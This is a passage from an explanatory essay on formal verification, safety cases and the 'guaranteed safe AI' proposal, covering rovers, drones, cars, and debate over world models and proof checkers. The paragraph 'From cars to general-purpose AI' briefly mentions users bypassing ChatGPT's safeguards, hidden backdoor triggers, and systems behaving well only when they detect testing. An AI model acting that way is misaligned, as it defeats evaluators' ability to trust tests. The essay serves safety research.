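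They also used a simulated lunar rover to show why the search for bad errors has to be exhaustive. The error in the rover's estimate of its position grew by up to 10 centimetres for every second it drove without headlights. The researchers tried 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on a grid, but these runs missed many states from which the worst errors lead to a collision. The exhaustive calculation found those states, and the researchers also used it to work out how long the rover can drive in the dark before it must switch on its lights.

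### Using the error bound while driving

A contract can also work in reverse, from an estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it. A vehicle on the road has only the estimate, so its computer can find this set and act on the most dangerous state in it. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used such a set, which contains the true value with high probability, to land a quadcopter safely on a pad, while a controller without the set failed.

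Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tried the same idea on simulated cars that follow another vehicle by camera in rain and fog. They collected 45 scenarios in which misperception caused a safety violation. With the correction, the car stayed safe in 33 of them, and in the corrected scenarios it took only 2.8% longer to finish. They attribute the other 12 failures to error sets that did not always contain the true state. The correction is valuable, but like the landing results, it is only as reliable as the learned error set.

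The errors a vehicle makes also depend on where it operates. In January 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing Mitra's approach for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft that year. An error bound established at one airfield may not hold at sea. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a second step that uses data from the deployment site to estimate the probability that the verified model describes that site.

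### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine a proof with measurements because the proof reduces the question of harm to a question about assumptions. If harm can occur only when at least one of n assumptions fails, and assumption i fails with probability pᵢ, then

probability of harm ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

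Suppose a proof that a plane lands safely relies on assumptions about the lighting, the perception errors and the software. On any one flight, the probability is at most 1 in 1,000 that the light falls outside the accepted range, 1 in 10,000 that the errors exceed their bound, and 1 in 100,000 that the program departs from the model. The probability of a bad landing is then at most the sum of these, about 1 in 900, even if the failures are related. Lighting accounts for most of that sum, so a better light sensor would help far more than another review of the code.

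*ScenicProver* (2025) combines proof and testing for a simulated drone that has to stay inside a corridor in windy conditions. The drone estimates distances using satellite navigation and a camera. Each sensor has a contract that limits its error only under its rated conditions, which are good reception for satellite navigation and little wind for the camera. The tool uses these contracts and those of the controllers to prove that the drone stays in the corridor whenever all the rated conditions hold. Simulated flights provide the evidence for all other conditions, so testing can concentrate on those. If, for example, the rated conditions hold 90% of the time and tests show that the drone fails in at most 2% of the remaining cases, it fails in at most 0.2% of all cases.

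Such figures can go out of date even if the machine does not change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a car's test record may stop being a good guide if people start driving more aggressively around automated vehicles once they are used to them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict accidents accurately for one driving program but badly for its successor, because the new program might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way nobody has modelled. The sum above also includes only the assumptions that somebody has thought of, so it omits the risk of falling boulders if no engineer has considered it.

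### From cars to general-purpose AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of highly capable AI systems to present safety cases with quantitative guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They think tests alone cannot support such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users still found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Testers also have practically no way to find a trigger that an attacker has hidden in a model unless they already know it, and a system could behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

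Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. For the toy car, the world model is the rules of its motion, the specification is that the gap stays above zero, and the proof is the argument that it does. For an AI system that manages a power grid, the world model would describe the lines and generators, and the specification would forbid overloads. The AI system could be an opaque neural network, provided that a gatekeeper, in effect a safety filter for general-purpose AI, let through only actions that came with a valid proof.

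The proof depends mostly on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and to overestimate them where it cannot be exact. The specification is also hard to write. To turn "Never do anything that may plausibly cause harm to a human" into a formal requirement, someone must first define both harm and causation mathematically, and the existing proposals for such definitions are only theoretical. Developers may therefore have to work with several specifications, or with a probability distribution over them.

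### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can build the world model for the threats that matter most. One example is a machine that makes DNA to order and must never produce anything that harms people. Whether a new virus is harmful depends on what it does in a human body over weeks or years, and biologists are far from being able to calculate that. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with perfect equations, a simulation of a body would need detailed data on its starting state, which nobody can collect.

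Software that acts on the internet raises the same problem. An AI agent could send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server. To rule this out, the world model would have to contain that server's code, including the fault.

The critics also argue that claims about physical machines can't be proved in the way theorems are. Anyone who has the text of a mathematical proof can check all of it. A proof about a DNA machine only covers the design, and a buyer still has to check that every circuit in the actual machine matches it. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even inspect the computer it runs on.

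Supporters reply that many useful guarantees require modeling much less of the world. The maker of a DNA synthesizer, for example, could limit the proof to showing that the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. That proof would not require simulating how the sequences affect the body. Tamper-resistant hardware could help confirm that a particular machine is the one the proof describes. Biologists would still have to get the list right, but a hijacked computer could not add to it.

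Supporters also reply that a model can be true without being exact. To show that an engine will not overheat, an engineer needs a reliable upper limit on its temperature, not a forecast. For viruses, some supporters suggest rejecting every sequence that might produce a viral protein that helps the virus enter a human cell. They accept that this would also reject some useful gene therapies. A monitor could compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup when they diverge.

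These replies are convincing where a limit is true and tight enough to leave the system useful. Engineers know such limits for power lines and, within a given kind of weather, for brakes. Nobody has one for human psychology that would allow ordinary conversation but rule out manipulation, and some supporters of the approach agree that it suits chatbots poorly. A cautious model can quickly become useless even where the physics is simple, as the 700-metre gap on a summer road shows. A narrow guarantee also doesn't cover harms outside its specification, so a check on human cells would not protect crops.

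### Cheaper proofs

When the debate began, formal proofs took experts so much time that there was reason to doubt anyone would produce them for large systems. That reason is now much weaker. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, until then a famous open problem about the limits of efficient computation. OpenAI also released a formal version for the proof checker Lean, which verifies every step mechanically, so mathematicians need not trust the AI system that wrote the proof. An AI system that can prove such a theorem should also be able to write many of the proofs that engineers need, including the scripts that KeYmaera X still requires for some of its case studies.

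Unlike a proof in pure mathematics, a safety proof relies on a model that may misdescribe the physical world. An AI system could prove almost instantly that the toy car stops in time if each second of braking reduces its speed by at least 5 metres per second, but someone would still have to find out whether the brakes do that on a wet road. Building the model was often more work than verifying it, as it was for the NASA group that checked part of the Remote Agent.

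AI systems can help with models too, for example by suggesting equations or looking for real behaviour that a model excludes. But if an AI system writes the model, the specification and the proof, the checker confirms only that the proof is valid for that model and specification. It would accept a valid proof that the car stops even if the model assumed that the road is never wet. People therefore need to be able to read the model and the specification, even if they never look at the proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the proposal appeared, has funded research on this through its Safeguarded AI programme. The work includes a language for world models that can express both probabilities and quantities for which only limits are known.
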